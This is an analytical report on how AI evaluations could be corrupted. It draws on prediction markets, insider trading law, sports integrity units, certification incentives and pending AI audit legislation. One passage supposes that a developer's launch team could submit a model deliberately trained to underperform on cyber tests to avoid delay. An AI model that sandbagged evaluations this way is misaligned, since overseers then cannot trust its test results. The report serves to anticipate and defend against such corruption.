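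That would be a good return for a hobbyist but a very poor one for anyone with a career to lose. It is also far less than a bribe would cost. In the earlier example, a trader needed to gain more than $3.2 million before bribing an evaluator made sense, so the market would have to be hundreds of times deeper. If it grew that much, Arena's staff would be at more risk than its voting system, because one of them might be able to change the table without casting any votes.

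With $100,000 on the other side, the same attack would have an expected gain of about $67,000. But the attacker would have to stake about $67,000, which would stand out in a market where the average trade is $51. The attacker could split the bet among many accounts, as the people behind the KPMG bets seem to have done.

### Contracts that reward corruption

Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue that exchanges should refuse to list some contracts. A stock market raises money for companies, but a prediction market produces nothing of value except the forecast in its prices, which better-informed traders improve. Macey and Enriques would therefore leave lawfully informed traders alone and use existing law against people who betray an employer's or a government's confidence. They worry more about "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcome a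 trader can materially influence, directly or through other people.

Macey and Enriques take as their model a British law of 1774 that barred people from insuring the life of someone in whom they had no interest. A stranger who holds such a policy gains from the insured person's death, so the law removed the incentive to kill instead of relying on prosecution afterwards. Macey and Enriques would treat bets on a single baseball pitch, or on the words a chief executive will use, in the same way. During one earnings call, the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out the whole list of words that people had bet he would say.

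Refusing to list such contracts does little harm, since few people need a forecast of the next pitch. It also removes the need to prove a motive for an act that looks normal. Other legal scholars, whom Macey and Enriques cite, would allow these contracts and punish manipulation severely. That works only if somebody can detect the manipulation, so it would do little about an evaluator who took an extra week over a report.

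Macey and Enriques would make exceptions where the stakes are trivial, cheating would be easy to catch, businesses need the contract to protect themselves against a loss, or safeguards such as independent checks and betting limits remove the danger. A contract on the Arena ranking is a borderline case under these rules. Thousands of people vote and the settlement rule is clear, but a small group runs the website that settles the bet, and organised voters might change the result of a close race.

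The exception for trivial stakes would probably cover today's Arena contracts. But the exception looks weaker for an AI ranking than for a celebrity's choice of words, because many people who never bet rely on the ranking. Someone who rigged it to win $4,000 would also mislead companies about to spend millions on a model.

### Does open trading expose cheats?

Polymarket argues that its public record of trades makes misconduct easier to find. In April 2026 it announced a tool, built by the data firm Chainalysis, that looks for patterns suggesting inside knowledge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026). Chepkova's *Polymarket Puts Surveillance Controls on Display before US Midterms* (2026) reports that Polymarket had referred more than 100 cases to law enforcement by the end of August.

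The KPMG bets support this argument up to a point. Users noticed from public trades that some successful accounts concentrated on one auditor's clients, and MEXC published an account of the pattern in February. The Wall Street Journal reported on the cluster in September. Anyone could see that the accounts won suspiciously often, but the public trades didn't show who owned them.

Knowing traders' identities may matter more than openness. GBH (2026) reported that Kalshi caught an editor for the YouTuber MrBeast after he had traded only about $4,000 on markets related to his employer. Because Kalshi knew who he was, it could name him, suspend him and report him to the regulator. It has since said it will ask traders for employment details before they can use some vulnerable contracts.

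Screening also flags many innocent people. Macey and Enriques describe a study by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that flagged about 198,000 unusual positions on prediction markets. These won 75.0% of the time, barely more than the 74.4% their prices implied, although the most suspicious group did far better. Mitts and Ofir conclude that trading data cannot show whether a trader broke a duty to anyone. Someone who rigged one Arena contract and then stopped would be even harder to find, because a single win looks like luck.

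Exchanges can gain from insiders' bets as well as from keeping insiders out. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that they have courted people with inside information, whose bets they describe as a useful "signal". The people who settle disputes may also have conflicts of interest. According to AlienWP, The Wall Street Journal linked more than 60% of the active voters who decide disputed Polymarket contracts to accounts on the exchange, though this does not show that they voted on their own bets. Contracts with a clear rule, such as first place at noon, should produce fewer disputes than those that depend on interpretation.

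### What the exchanges and the regulator forbid

In early 2026 both large exchanges barred people from trading contracts tied to their employers. Polymarket also banned bets based on insider tips and bets by anyone in "a position of authority" over the outcome, KEYT reported. An Arena employee who bet on the ranking would break these rules, as would an OpenAI manager who bet on a release date.

The position of outside evaluators is less clear. Researchers at Transluce do not work for OpenAI, and whether they have "authority" over a launch depends on how much OpenAI listens to them. A volunteer who votes on Arena has no authority, though rigging the vote might count as fraud. Any of these people could also ignore the rules on a platform with anonymous accounts and hope that nobody traces the bet.

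US law is narrower than the exchanges' rules. The main provision, the CFTC's Rule 180.1, prohibits fraud and deception, but not trading on non-public information as such. Levin and colleagues explain that a trader generally breaks the rule only by deceptively obtaining or using information in breach of a duty to its source. An embedded evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement would probably owe such a duty, but somebody who overheard the result in a café probably would not. A separate law restricts federal employees' trading on what they learn at work, so it should apply to staff who test AI models for the government.

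Criminal prosecutors who rely on the general fraud laws may have more trouble. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of an executive who traded on an employer's unpublished plans. It held that confidential business information counts as property under those laws only if it has commercial value to the company. A nonprofit evaluator that gives its reports away might struggle to show that an unpublished score had that kind of value.

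The CFTC can also act against the contracts themselves. Exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. In June 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would distinguish narrow events that individuals can influence from broad outcomes with objective settlement criteria. The proposal would also count possible misuse of inside information against a contract. Macey and Enriques want the agency to drop that factor in most cases, because it would discourage the informed trading that makes prices accurate. The factor seems more useful for AI evaluation than they allow, since people with early access to a result can often change it.

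The CFTC's settlements so far have been weak deterrents. In August it ordered a former White House teleprompter operator to give up nearly $108,000 in profits from bets on what President Trump would say and to pay a penalty of about $65,000, according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026). The agency reduced the penalty because he cooperated. Someone who risked only those sums would profit on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 62%. Losing a job or going to prison would be a stronger deterrent.

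A case settled in July comes closer to a bettor changing the result. Former congressman George Santos had bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and meanwhile posted misleading statements about his plans. He gave up about $17,570, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban.

### The easiest AI contracts to corrupt

| Contract on | Who could change the result | Main obstacle |
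|---|---|---|
| The date of an evaluator's report | The evaluator, or the developer reviewing the draft | Probably little money to win |
| The release date of a model | A few managers, or a tester who asks for more time | Colleagues may question the change |
| First place in a close Arena race | Arena's staff, developers or organised voters | Arena can discard suspicious votes |
| First place for a company far behind | Arena's staff, or thousands of false votes | A sudden jump would be obvious |
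| A score on a repeatable test | The evaluator, or whoever supplies the model | Another team can repeat the test |

Contracts on release dates look the most exposed to corruption. A few people decide when to launch a model, and they can always explain a short delay. Traders can also bet far more on such events than the Mistral contract's liquidity would have allowed, as the $309,486 of bets before OpenAI's browser launch shows. Arena contracts depend more directly on an evaluation, but in most months changing the result would mean overturning thousands of honest votes.

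For now, the people best placed to cheat in bets on a model's release date are the developer's own staff, including those who run internal safety tests. Outside evaluators could do the same if developers or governments let them delay a launch. An evaluator who had bet that a model would not be released by the end of the month could win by asking for three more days of testing. This could be hard to detect, because a careful evaluator might make the same request.

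## How do sports integrity units detect manipulation, and do they work?

An integrity unit's job is to prevent, detect and punish manipulation in a sport. Units regularly catch people who fix matches, but it is much harder to tell whether they reduce fixing overall. They have two tools that AI evaluation lacks: bookmakers warn them about strange bets, and the people they investigate have agreed in advance to hand over their phones.

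### How the tennis agency works

In January 2016, leaked documents led to accusations that tennis had failed to act on match-fixing, and its governing bodies commissioned an independent review, which reported in 2018. At the time, tennis's investigators belonged to the Tennis Integrity Unit, an arm of the International Tennis Federation. The federation also sold the live scores that let people bet on the lowest tier. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) replaced the unit on January 1, 2021. Creating a separate body had been one of the review's key recommendations, according to the ITIA's *New Anti-Corruption Body For Tennis Confirmed For 2021* (2020).

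The men's and women's tennis tours, the sport's international federation and the organisers of the four Grand Slam tournaments each pay a seventh of the International Tennis Integrity Agency's budget. The agency spent $16.3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*, including about a third on anti-doping operations and $2.8 million on hearings and other legal costs. Five of its nine directors, including the chair, are independent, and the other four represent the funders. But the funders also help set the budget, and people from the governing bodies fill four of the six seats on the committee that reviews the rules.

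The ITIA's *Tennis Anti-Corruption Program* binds every "covered person", which includes players, coaches, agents, relatives, umpires and tournament staff. A player who stops competing without formally retiring stays covered for two years. A player who retires knowing that an investigation is under way also remains covered. The gamblers who pay for fixes are usually not covered, so only the police can pursue them.

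Covered persons may not bet on any tennis match, including matches they aren't involved in. They also may not sell inside information, such as news of an injury, or work for a company that takes bets on tennis. Tournaments may still promote betting under commercial deals that the governing bodies allow, so a bookmaker can sponsor an event where players can't wear its logo.

Anyone who receives a corrupt approach must report it as soon as possible, even if nobody mentions money. They must also report suspicions about other people. Failing to report is itself an offence, with a maximum penalty of a life ban. This duty could make bribery much riskier. In the earlier example, one in five of those who refused a bribe reported the offer, which gave each approach a 10% risk of exposure. If the duty led four in five to report it, the risk would be 40%.

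Players don't always comply, partly because they fear being identified. In September 2025 the agency opened a confidential WhatsApp line that also accepts anonymous messages. The line received 54 messages by the end of the year, and about one in seven reported a corrupt approach.

The rules give a defence to someone who took part in a fix because they reasonably believed that their own or a relative's life or safety was at serious risk, but not to someone who feared only for their career. To use the defence, the person must also have promptly reported what they had done.

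The agency's most useful power is probably its right to demand evidence. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, it can require any covered person to hand over phones, bank statements, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency records, immediately where practical. Players waive any legal right to refuse when they enter a tournament. Those who refuse commit an offence, and whoever hears the case may assume the missing evidence would have counted against them. In July 2025 the agency announced that it had suspended two players, Rakhimbek Ibrakhimov and Lauro Milanovic, for failing to cooperate with an investigation, according to INTERPOL's *IST Bi-Weekly Bulletin* (2025).

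For lesser offences, the agency sets the penalty itself, up to a three-year ban and a $40,000 fine, and the accused has ten working days to appeal to an independent hearing officer. In serious cases, the accused can ask for a hearing or accept the proposed penalty with a 25% discount. If they don't reply, the full penalty takes effect. A hearing officer can impose at most a life ban and a $250,000 fine, plus any corrupt winnings. Either side may appeal that decision to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland.

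Recent penalties vary widely. In October 2026 the agency banned Stefan Milićević, a 29-year-old Serbian player, for 24 years and fined him $70,000 for recruiting others to fix matches (La Verdad, *Suspenden por 24 años al tenista serbio Milicevic por amañar partidos*, 2026). *ITIA Bans Serbian Tennis Player for 24 Years After Match-Fixing Charges* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he had not answered the charges. A month later the agency suspended the Colombian player Daniel Salazar until May 2028 and fined him $10,000 for match-fixing and betting on tennis (Tupikova, *ITIA Suspends Daniel Salazar Over Match-Fixing and Tennis Bets*, 2026).

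### From odd betting to a verdict

Monitoring systems look for betting odds that don't fit the match. *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) explains that a computer model forecasts the result during play, and the system compares this forecast with bookmakers' odds from around the world. A large gap raises suspicion.

Suppose two evenly matched players play a best-of-three match. The player who wins the first set has a 75% chance of winning the match, because the opponent has to win two sets in a row. At fair odds, a winning $1 bet on the leader would return about $1.33. If bookmakers are still offering $2, which implies a 50% chance, people are probably betting heavily on the player who is behind. They may have noticed that the leader is limping, or know that the leader has agreed to lose.

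The data company Sportradar runs one of the largest of these systems. It tracks the odds at more than 600 bookmakers and individual accounts at hundreds of betting companies, according to Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026). Account data can reveal a fix that doesn't show in the main odds. In one football match, the main odds hardly moved, but several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks placed similar, unusually large bets on them within minutes of one another. The software flagged the bets, and human analysts, who review every alert, confirmed that they were suspicious.

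A World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal, later replayed, shows how an alert can lead to a verdict. Sportradar spotted unusual betting on the match, which raised the alarm, according to SCMP. The referee, Joseph Lamptey, had given South Africa a penalty for handball, although the ball had hit the Senegalese defender's knee. FIFA banned him for life four months after the match. When he appealed, the Court of Arbitration for Sport concluded that he had deliberately made two wrong decisions so that enough goals would be scored for certain bets to win. Either the betting or a bad refereeing decision could have had an innocent explanation on its own, but it was hard to find one that covered both.

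Tennis cases usually take longer. The ITIA charged Maikel Villalona, a player from the Dominican Republic, in October 2025, mainly over a 2022 doubles match, and banned him that December, according to EssentiallySports' *Two Tennis Pros Slammed With Combined Six Years Ban*. The ITIA's *Nastja Kolar and Alexandra Riley have been banned from the sport* announced life bans for offences committed between 2015 and 2020. Both players had been suspended since March 2023.

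### How much an alert proves

Even an accurate monitoring system can produce more false alerts than true ones, because most matches are honest. In this invented example, a system monitors 10,000 matches, of which 1% are fixed. It flags 80% of the fixed matches and 2% of the honest ones:

- 100 fixed matches produce 80 true alerts, and the system misses the other 20.
- 9,900 honest matches produce 198 false alerts.
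- 80 of the 278 alerts are right, or 29%.

*Why don't statistics reveal when sports matches have been fixed?* (Lucy, 2016) points out that attempts to identify rogue doctors and nurses from statistics face the same problem. The problem also gets worse as fixing becomes rarer. If only 0.1% of the matches were fixed, the same system would produce 8 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

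Human review can make alerts much more reliable. If analysts in the first example threw out 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones, 72 true and about 20 false alerts would remain, so 78% would be right. The tennis agency, the ITIA, still treats an alert only as a reason to look further, because wrong odds, a tired or injured player, or a well-informed bettor can also produce strange betting. After one alert about a doubles match at Wimbledon, it investigated fully and found no evidence of wrongdoing.

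Tennis hearings use the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which means that the offence must be more likely than not. An unreviewed alert with a 29% chance of being right does not meet that standard. Adding one more piece of evidence, such as an unexplained payment, would be enough if that evidence was at least two and a half times as likely in a fixed match as in an honest one. Football cases usually require "comfortable satisfaction", which is stricter than the tennis standard but less strict than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. If we treat it as a 75% chance, the extra evidence would have to be about seven and a half times as likely in a fixed match.

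A low standard of proof makes it easier to convict people who hide evidence well, but it also means more innocent people are convicted. If every case only just met the tennis standard, nearly half of the people convicted would be innocent. Real cases are often much stronger, especially when investigators have found messages on a phone.

Betting data can be enough to support a sanction when it covers many matches. Forrest and McHale report that the Court of Arbitration for Sport has accepted monitoring results as primary evidence. In 2018 UEFA, European football's governing body, banned the Albanian club Skënderbeu for ten years, relying heavily on betting reports about more than 50 matches, and the court upheld the ban. An honest club would be very unlikely to attract that many alerts unless the forecasting model made the same error on its matches every time.

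### Why the counts differ

The other main source of alerts is the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which represents more than 90 betting companies and analyses their customers' bets. The figures in its *2025 Sports Betting Integrity Report* look quite different from those of the tennis agency and Sportradar.

| Organisation | What it counted in 2025 | All sports | Tennis | Tennis, change from 2024 | Sanctions it imposed or supported |
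|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIA | Alerts it received about its members' events | – | 68 | −28% | 47 people |
| IBIA | Alerts it sent to the authorities | 300 | 74 | +28% | 24 people, teams and clubs |
| Sportradar | Matches it judged suspicious | 1,116 | 78 | +13% | 125 |

Depending on which of these reports they read, someone could conclude that tennis was getting cleaner or more corrupt. The reports differ partly because the organisations cover different matches. Of IBIA's 74 tennis alerts, 29 concerned events outside the main professional tours, leaving 45 comparable with the agency's. Sportradar also sees bets placed with companies that don't belong to IBIA, and it applies its own test of what is suspicious. The three totals can't be added together because a single match may appear in all of them.

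Quarterly figures are an even less reliable guide. The ITIA received 21 alerts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 9 a year earlier. IBIA's tennis alerts also rose in that quarter, from 10 to 16, but fell from 15 to 9 in the next, according to IBIA's *Integrity Report* (2026).

Dividing the agency's 47 sanctions by its 68 alerts would not give a conviction rate, because sanctions come years after the matches they concern. The number of sanctions also depends on where the police have been active. Eighteen of the 47 people sanctioned were French, probably because police in Belgium and France had broken up a large fixing network, not because French players are unusually corrupt.

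### Fewer alerts or fewer fixes?

Tennis alerts have fallen substantially over the past decade. Reuters' *Integrity unit says 48 match alerts received this year* (2016) reported 48 alerts for the year as of April 2016, compared with 9 in the first quarter of 2025. AP's *4 Wimbledon, French Open matches flagged for unusual betting* reported 53 for one April-to-June period, down from 73 a year earlier, and there were 10 in the same months of 2025.

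This may well reflect some real improvement. After the review, the federation agreed to invest heavily in anti-corruption measures on its lower tiers, according to SportBusiness' *TIU and ITF announce major new integrity investment into World Tennis Tour*. But the number of alerts also depends on what bookmakers look for and choose to share. The ITIA has warned that its count may rise as bookmakers give it more information. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) links a 29% rise in its alerts to wider coverage and better analysis. A fall could likewise result from weaker monitoring, or from fixers who have learned to avoid it.

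There is good evidence that alerts miss a lot of manipulation. In 2025, the ITIA proved more cases where the behaviour had not triggered an alert than cases where it had. A fixer who places small bets, or uses a bookmaker that shares nothing with investigators, may leave no visible trace in the odds. Such cases have to start with a tip, a seized phone or information from the police.

The share of matches Sportradar judged suspicious fell from one in 608 in 2024 to one in 709 in 2025, but nearly all of that drop came from monitoring about 15% more matches. The number of suspicious matches fell by only 12, from 1,128 to 1,116. If fixers had little interest in the added matches, the rate would have fallen even if fixing continued as before.

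The same data fit the idea that enforcement moves fixing elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2025, suspicious matches fell by 66 in Europe and 64 in South America but rose by 43 in Africa, 41 in North and Central America and 36 in Asia. Suspicious matches fell by 112 in football and rose by 25% in all other sports combined. Sportradar attributes these shifts to stronger enforcement deterring fixers in Europe and to criminal networks testing new markets. But better detection could explain part of the rise. Suspicious cricket matches rose from 16 to 59, which Sportradar attributes partly to its improved software.

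Something similar may be happening within tennis. Alerts on the lowest men's and women's tiers fell from 46 to 20 in 2025, which accounts for almost the whole drop in the agency's total. On the men's Challenger tour, one level below the main tour, alerts rose from 23 to 28. Fixers may have moved up to matches that attract more betting, but a rise of five could easily be due to chance.

Outside researchers have mostly studied whether detection works, not whether fixing has fallen. Rodenberg and Feustel (2014), in *Forensic Sports Analytics*, concluded that a large, irrational move away from the betting price a model predicts is a sign that a tennis match is fixed. One comparison of this kind found about 23 such matches a year but did not allow for injuries or recent form, according to *Study shows unusual betting patterns in almost two dozen matches a year*. Forrest and McHale evaluated Sportradar's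 system in 2015, but *The Use of Forensic Statistics to Identify Corruption in Sport* lists their evaluation as a commissioned report, though they later published their methods in an academic journal.

A trial like the one in Gujarat would provide more convincing evidence. A sport could randomly choose some tournaments for extra phone checks and interviews, then compare their results with those of other tournaments, using a measure that doesn't depend on alerts. Sumo offers a rough version of this comparison, because the suspicious wins disappeared while the press was covering the allegations. The risk of exposure can therefore deter fixing, at least for a while, but in sumo that risk came from journalists, not an integrity unit.

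Displacement across borders is a particular problem because a unit's contracts don't bind gamblers, and its investigators can't arrest anyone. The Council of Europe's Macolin Convention, first signed in 2014 and in force since 2019, is meant to close this gap. Countries that ratify it must ensure their criminal law covers fixing that involves coercion, corruption or fraud. They must also set up a national platform where police, sports bodies and betting regulators share information. Sportradar credits wider adoption of the convention with part of Europe's decline in suspicious matches, but doesn't compare countries that have joined with those that haven't.

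### Who pays the investigators?

Tennis funds its own investigators, and bookmakers fund IBIA. Sportradar offers free monitoring to every sports federation and league through its *Universal Fraud Detection System*. It can afford this because it sells data and other services to the betting industry, so it profits from the betting it monitors.

Sports federations, data companies and bookmakers all have good reasons to want less fixing. Fixers usually take money from bookmakers, and few people will pay to watch a match they think is rigged. But they have a conflict of interest when the best remedy would reduce betting or embarrass the sport. The 2018 review recommended that tennis stop selling live scores from its lowest tier. That would have cost the federation and its data company money, whereas banning a low-ranked player costs them almost nothing. The lowest men's tier produced 16 alerts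 in 2025, so bookmakers were evidently still taking bets on it.

The ITIA describes itself in its *Privacy Policy* as "operationally independent from the sport of tennis". The independent majority on its board supports this claim, and the agency does not punish only unknown players. In 2025 it sanctioned David Marrero, who had won the men's season-ending doubles championship in 2013. It therefore seems able to investigate individuals impartially, but it is in a weaker position to challenge what its funders sell.

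The hearing officers' independence is also open to question. The supervisory board appoints them for two years and may renew their terms, so an officer who wants another term has some reason not to annoy the board, much as a skating judge does with a national federation. The right to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport limits this problem, but only in serious cases that reach a full hearing.

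### The cost of a wrong accusation

An innocent player can lose a lot before anyone hears the case, because a suspended player can't compete or earn prize money. The agency may suspend a player before charging them if an offence seems likely and it decides that the harm to tennis from letting them play outweighs the hardship. It normally announces the suspension after ten working days. A hearing officer can overturn the suspension only if "substantial evidence" does not support it, which the rules define as more than a "mere scintilla" and as evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

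Fighting a charge may cost a player more than accepting it. A hypothetical innocent player who earns $10,000 a year after expenses might face a one-year ban and a $5,000 fine. Accepting the penalty would cost $15,000, while a lawyer might cost $30,000. The hearing officer can't order the agency to pay the player's legal costs, so even a player certain to win would lose less money by accepting the penalty. An appeal can also lead to a heavier penalty. The annual totals could therefore include sanctions against people who did nothing wrong but couldn't afford to contest the charge.

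An investigation can leave a player under suspicion for a long time, even if it finds no evidence of wrongdoing. In August 2007 the betting exchange Betfair cancelled all bets on a match that Nikolay Davydenko, then ranked fourth in the world, lost after heavy betting against him. The men's tour let him keep playing but investigated him for more than a year before announcing that it had found no evidence that he had broken its rules. Sports bodies also sometimes impose penalties before they discover weaknesses in their case. INTERPOL reports that in 2025 Nigeria's football federation overturned several match-fixing sanctions, including a club's two-year suspension, because of insufficient evidence and procedural errors.

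The tennis agency accepts that acting too early can damage trust as much as acting too late. In 2025 it began piloting confidential counselling for people in doping and corruption cases, and free legal help at the start of doping cases. Under the anti-corruption rules, players still pay for their own lawyers at a hearing, whether they win or lose.

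## Which AI evaluations are likely to be targeted first?

Certificates that developers pay for will probably be targeted first, because the developer chooses the certifier and few buyers check the work. Government tests have far more money at stake, but bribing an official is a serious crime, so developers are more likely to deceive the testers than to bribe them. These predictions are inferences from the bribery formula and from what people did in sport, accounting and inspection.

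### What to measure

Seven factors matter most, and outsiders can put at least a rough number on each. They can estimate the value of changing one result from how far a report moves a developer's share price, or from the sales lost for each day a model stays off the market. They can often learn from a contract or staff list how few people could change the result. Apollo has six people at OpenAI, for example, and METR had the equivalent of two and a half at Anthropic. Another factor is how these people's pay compares with the value of the results they could change. An evaluator who earns $300,000 a year and can change a result worth $76 million controls about 250 times their salary.

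A result is repeatable if a second team could get the same score at a cost somebody would pay. Whether a pass mark makes small changes decisive depends on how far a typical score is from the mark, relative to the test's normal error. A developer's control over an evaluator can be measured by the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the developer and by how much notice the developer must give before ending the evaluator's access.

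The remaining factor is whether someone with little to lose can profit, which depends on how much they can stake without moving the price. That amount grew in November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. Other news may have contributed, but an evaluator's report could plausibly move the price as much as the plan did. The trader in the earlier example needed to gain $3.2 million before a bribe made sense. The thin Polymarket contract on Mistral could never have paid that much, but a $40 million position in Anthropic's shares would after an 8% rise. But few people with $40 million to stake have as little to lose as that trader, and regulators watch share trading more closely than event contracts.

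### Five kinds of evaluation

| Factor | Leaderboard based on votes | Company's private benchmark | Certificate the developer buys | Embedded evaluator's report | Government test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one changed result | High only near first place | Moderate | Small, but many firms want one | High near a share sale | Very high |
| Who could change it | One insider, or hundreds of voters | Anyone who holds the questions | One signatory | A small team | A few officials |
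| Their pay beside that value | Nothing, for voters | Low, for contractors | Low | Low | Very low |
| Can a second team repeat it? | Yes, with new votes | Only with the owner's help | Yes, but few would pay | Mostly not | Only with security clearance |
| Can a small change be decisive? | Yes, in a close race | Rarely | Yes, it is pass or fail | Rarely | Yes, at the threshold |
| Can someone with little to lose profit? | Yes, from small bets | Yes, by selling questions | Yes, a start-up short of money | Yes, from share trades | Yes, from share trades |
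| Who controls income or access? | Developers, in part | Developers, in part | The developer | The developer | The government |
| Main danger | Fraud on the evaluator | Bribery | Bribery | Coercion | Fraud on the evaluator |

(The ratings are judgments.)

The most likely offender in certification is a small developer that needs a certificate to close a sale. It would bribe the person who signs with the promise of next year's audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies using AI rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to test a system themselves, so a buyer can do little except trust the certificate. (Kalkar and Chowdhury work for organisations with a stake in independent evaluation.) A developer could instead give an honest certifier false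 records, but finding a lenient certifier takes less work. Each false certificate is worth so little that it may attract no attention until somebody finds hundreds of them.

Leaderboards will probably see more attempts at manipulation than certificates, though most will be petty. A developer has lawful ways to raise its ranking, such as testing many variants of a model, so the most likely offender is someone who has bet on the rankings and uses false votes to win a few thousand dollars. Arena can discard suspicious votes and collect new ones.

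A private benchmark keeps its questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, modelled this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the developer can't predict which tasks will come up, its best strategy is to improve the model broadly. Each round of testing reveals some tasks, however, and the developer gradually learns what to specialise in. They proved a limit on the resulting harm to society, which rises in proportion to

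m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number of all tasks that matter. Suppose N is 10,000 and each round reveals 100 tasks. After ten rounds, the limit has reached 9% of its maximum. If an insider sold the developer 5,000 tasks, it would jump to 33% overnight, as far as fifty honest rounds would take it. The evaluator could reveal fewer tasks per round, but scores would then depend more on luck.

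The most likely buyer of those tasks is an employee whose job depends on the score, and the most likely seller is a contractor who writes or checks questions. The contractor might be offered a job in return, as happened at KPMG.

Embedded evaluators face coercion more than bribery, because developers control their access. The most likely offender is a manager who dislikes a draft and can narrow the evaluator's next project, and the target is the person who runs the evaluator and has to keep it in business. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. This is a good argument for embedding evaluators, but embedding also means that no second team can repeat the work behind the most important findings.

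In a government test, the simplest crime is to submit a version of the model that the developer has trained to do badly on cyber tasks. The team responsible for the launch is most likely to do this, because a low score avoids delay and the team needs no accomplice among the testers. Bribing a federal official, by contrast, can bring up to 15 years in prison. The other danger is that a political appointee above the testers could pressure them to help or punish a developer, and outsiders could not check a classified result.

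### Laws that would raise the stakes

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What would depend on an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A large developer's compulsory yearly audit |
| California SB 813 | Law, but voluntary for developers | Nothing compulsory |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, as a pilot | Evidence a company can use when someone sues it |
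| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Whether a very large developer controls catastrophic risk well enough |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes | Whether the government hears of an imminent danger |
| Amodei's November plan | An outline | Possibly, when a new model may help build the next |

Only the Illinois law already requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies. The audits cover catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. California will let evaluators apply for official approval but won't require anyone to use them. In Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes can use the result in its defence in a civil lawsuit, so one favourable report could affect a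 large damages award. This gives the company a reason to want a lenient evaluator.

Europe relies less on outside auditors. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, and the European Commission can run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts. A voluntary code, which several leading developers have signed, adds outside evaluation in many cases. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for a yearly outside audit, but that audit covers how they run their services, not what a model can do.

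The main bill in Congress is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, puts the bill's threshold for a "very large" developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Each of these developers would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly audit, according to BillTrack50, another tracking service. The bill also sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a verifier that overlooked one unreported incident for 60 days could save the developer up to $60 million in fines.

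Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill because verifiers would compete and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed. The threat of losing a licence would discourage corruption if somebody checks the work. But garages that tested vehicle emissions passed more cars when they had more competitors. The word "retain" also suggests that developers would choose their verifiers.

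LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and could push an AI bill through, though the White House may resist.

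Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October, relies on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would forbid paying for a favorable result but not promising repeat business. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so one who wanted to help a developer could delay the report by taking longer to finish.

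According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the evaluators. Corrupting their findings would be less valuable because the court would examine the evidence afresh, but it might never learn of a danger the evaluators left out. Hashim adds that both federal bills would override the Illinois law, so its audits may never begin. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

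*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further than the draft. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to govern the pace of the most advanced work. Under that limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

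If an evaluator decided which models count as "much stronger", that decision could become very valuable to developers. Suppose using a new model in research is worth $10 million a day to its developer, and a changed result would cut the chance of having to wait to use it from 80% to 30%. The changed result would be worth $70 million if the wait were 14 days, and $375 million if it were 75 days. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of detection, a company had to gain $188 million before a bribe became profitable. A bribe to avoid the 75-day wait would therefore be profitable, unless exposure would cost the company much more than the $500 million assumed there.

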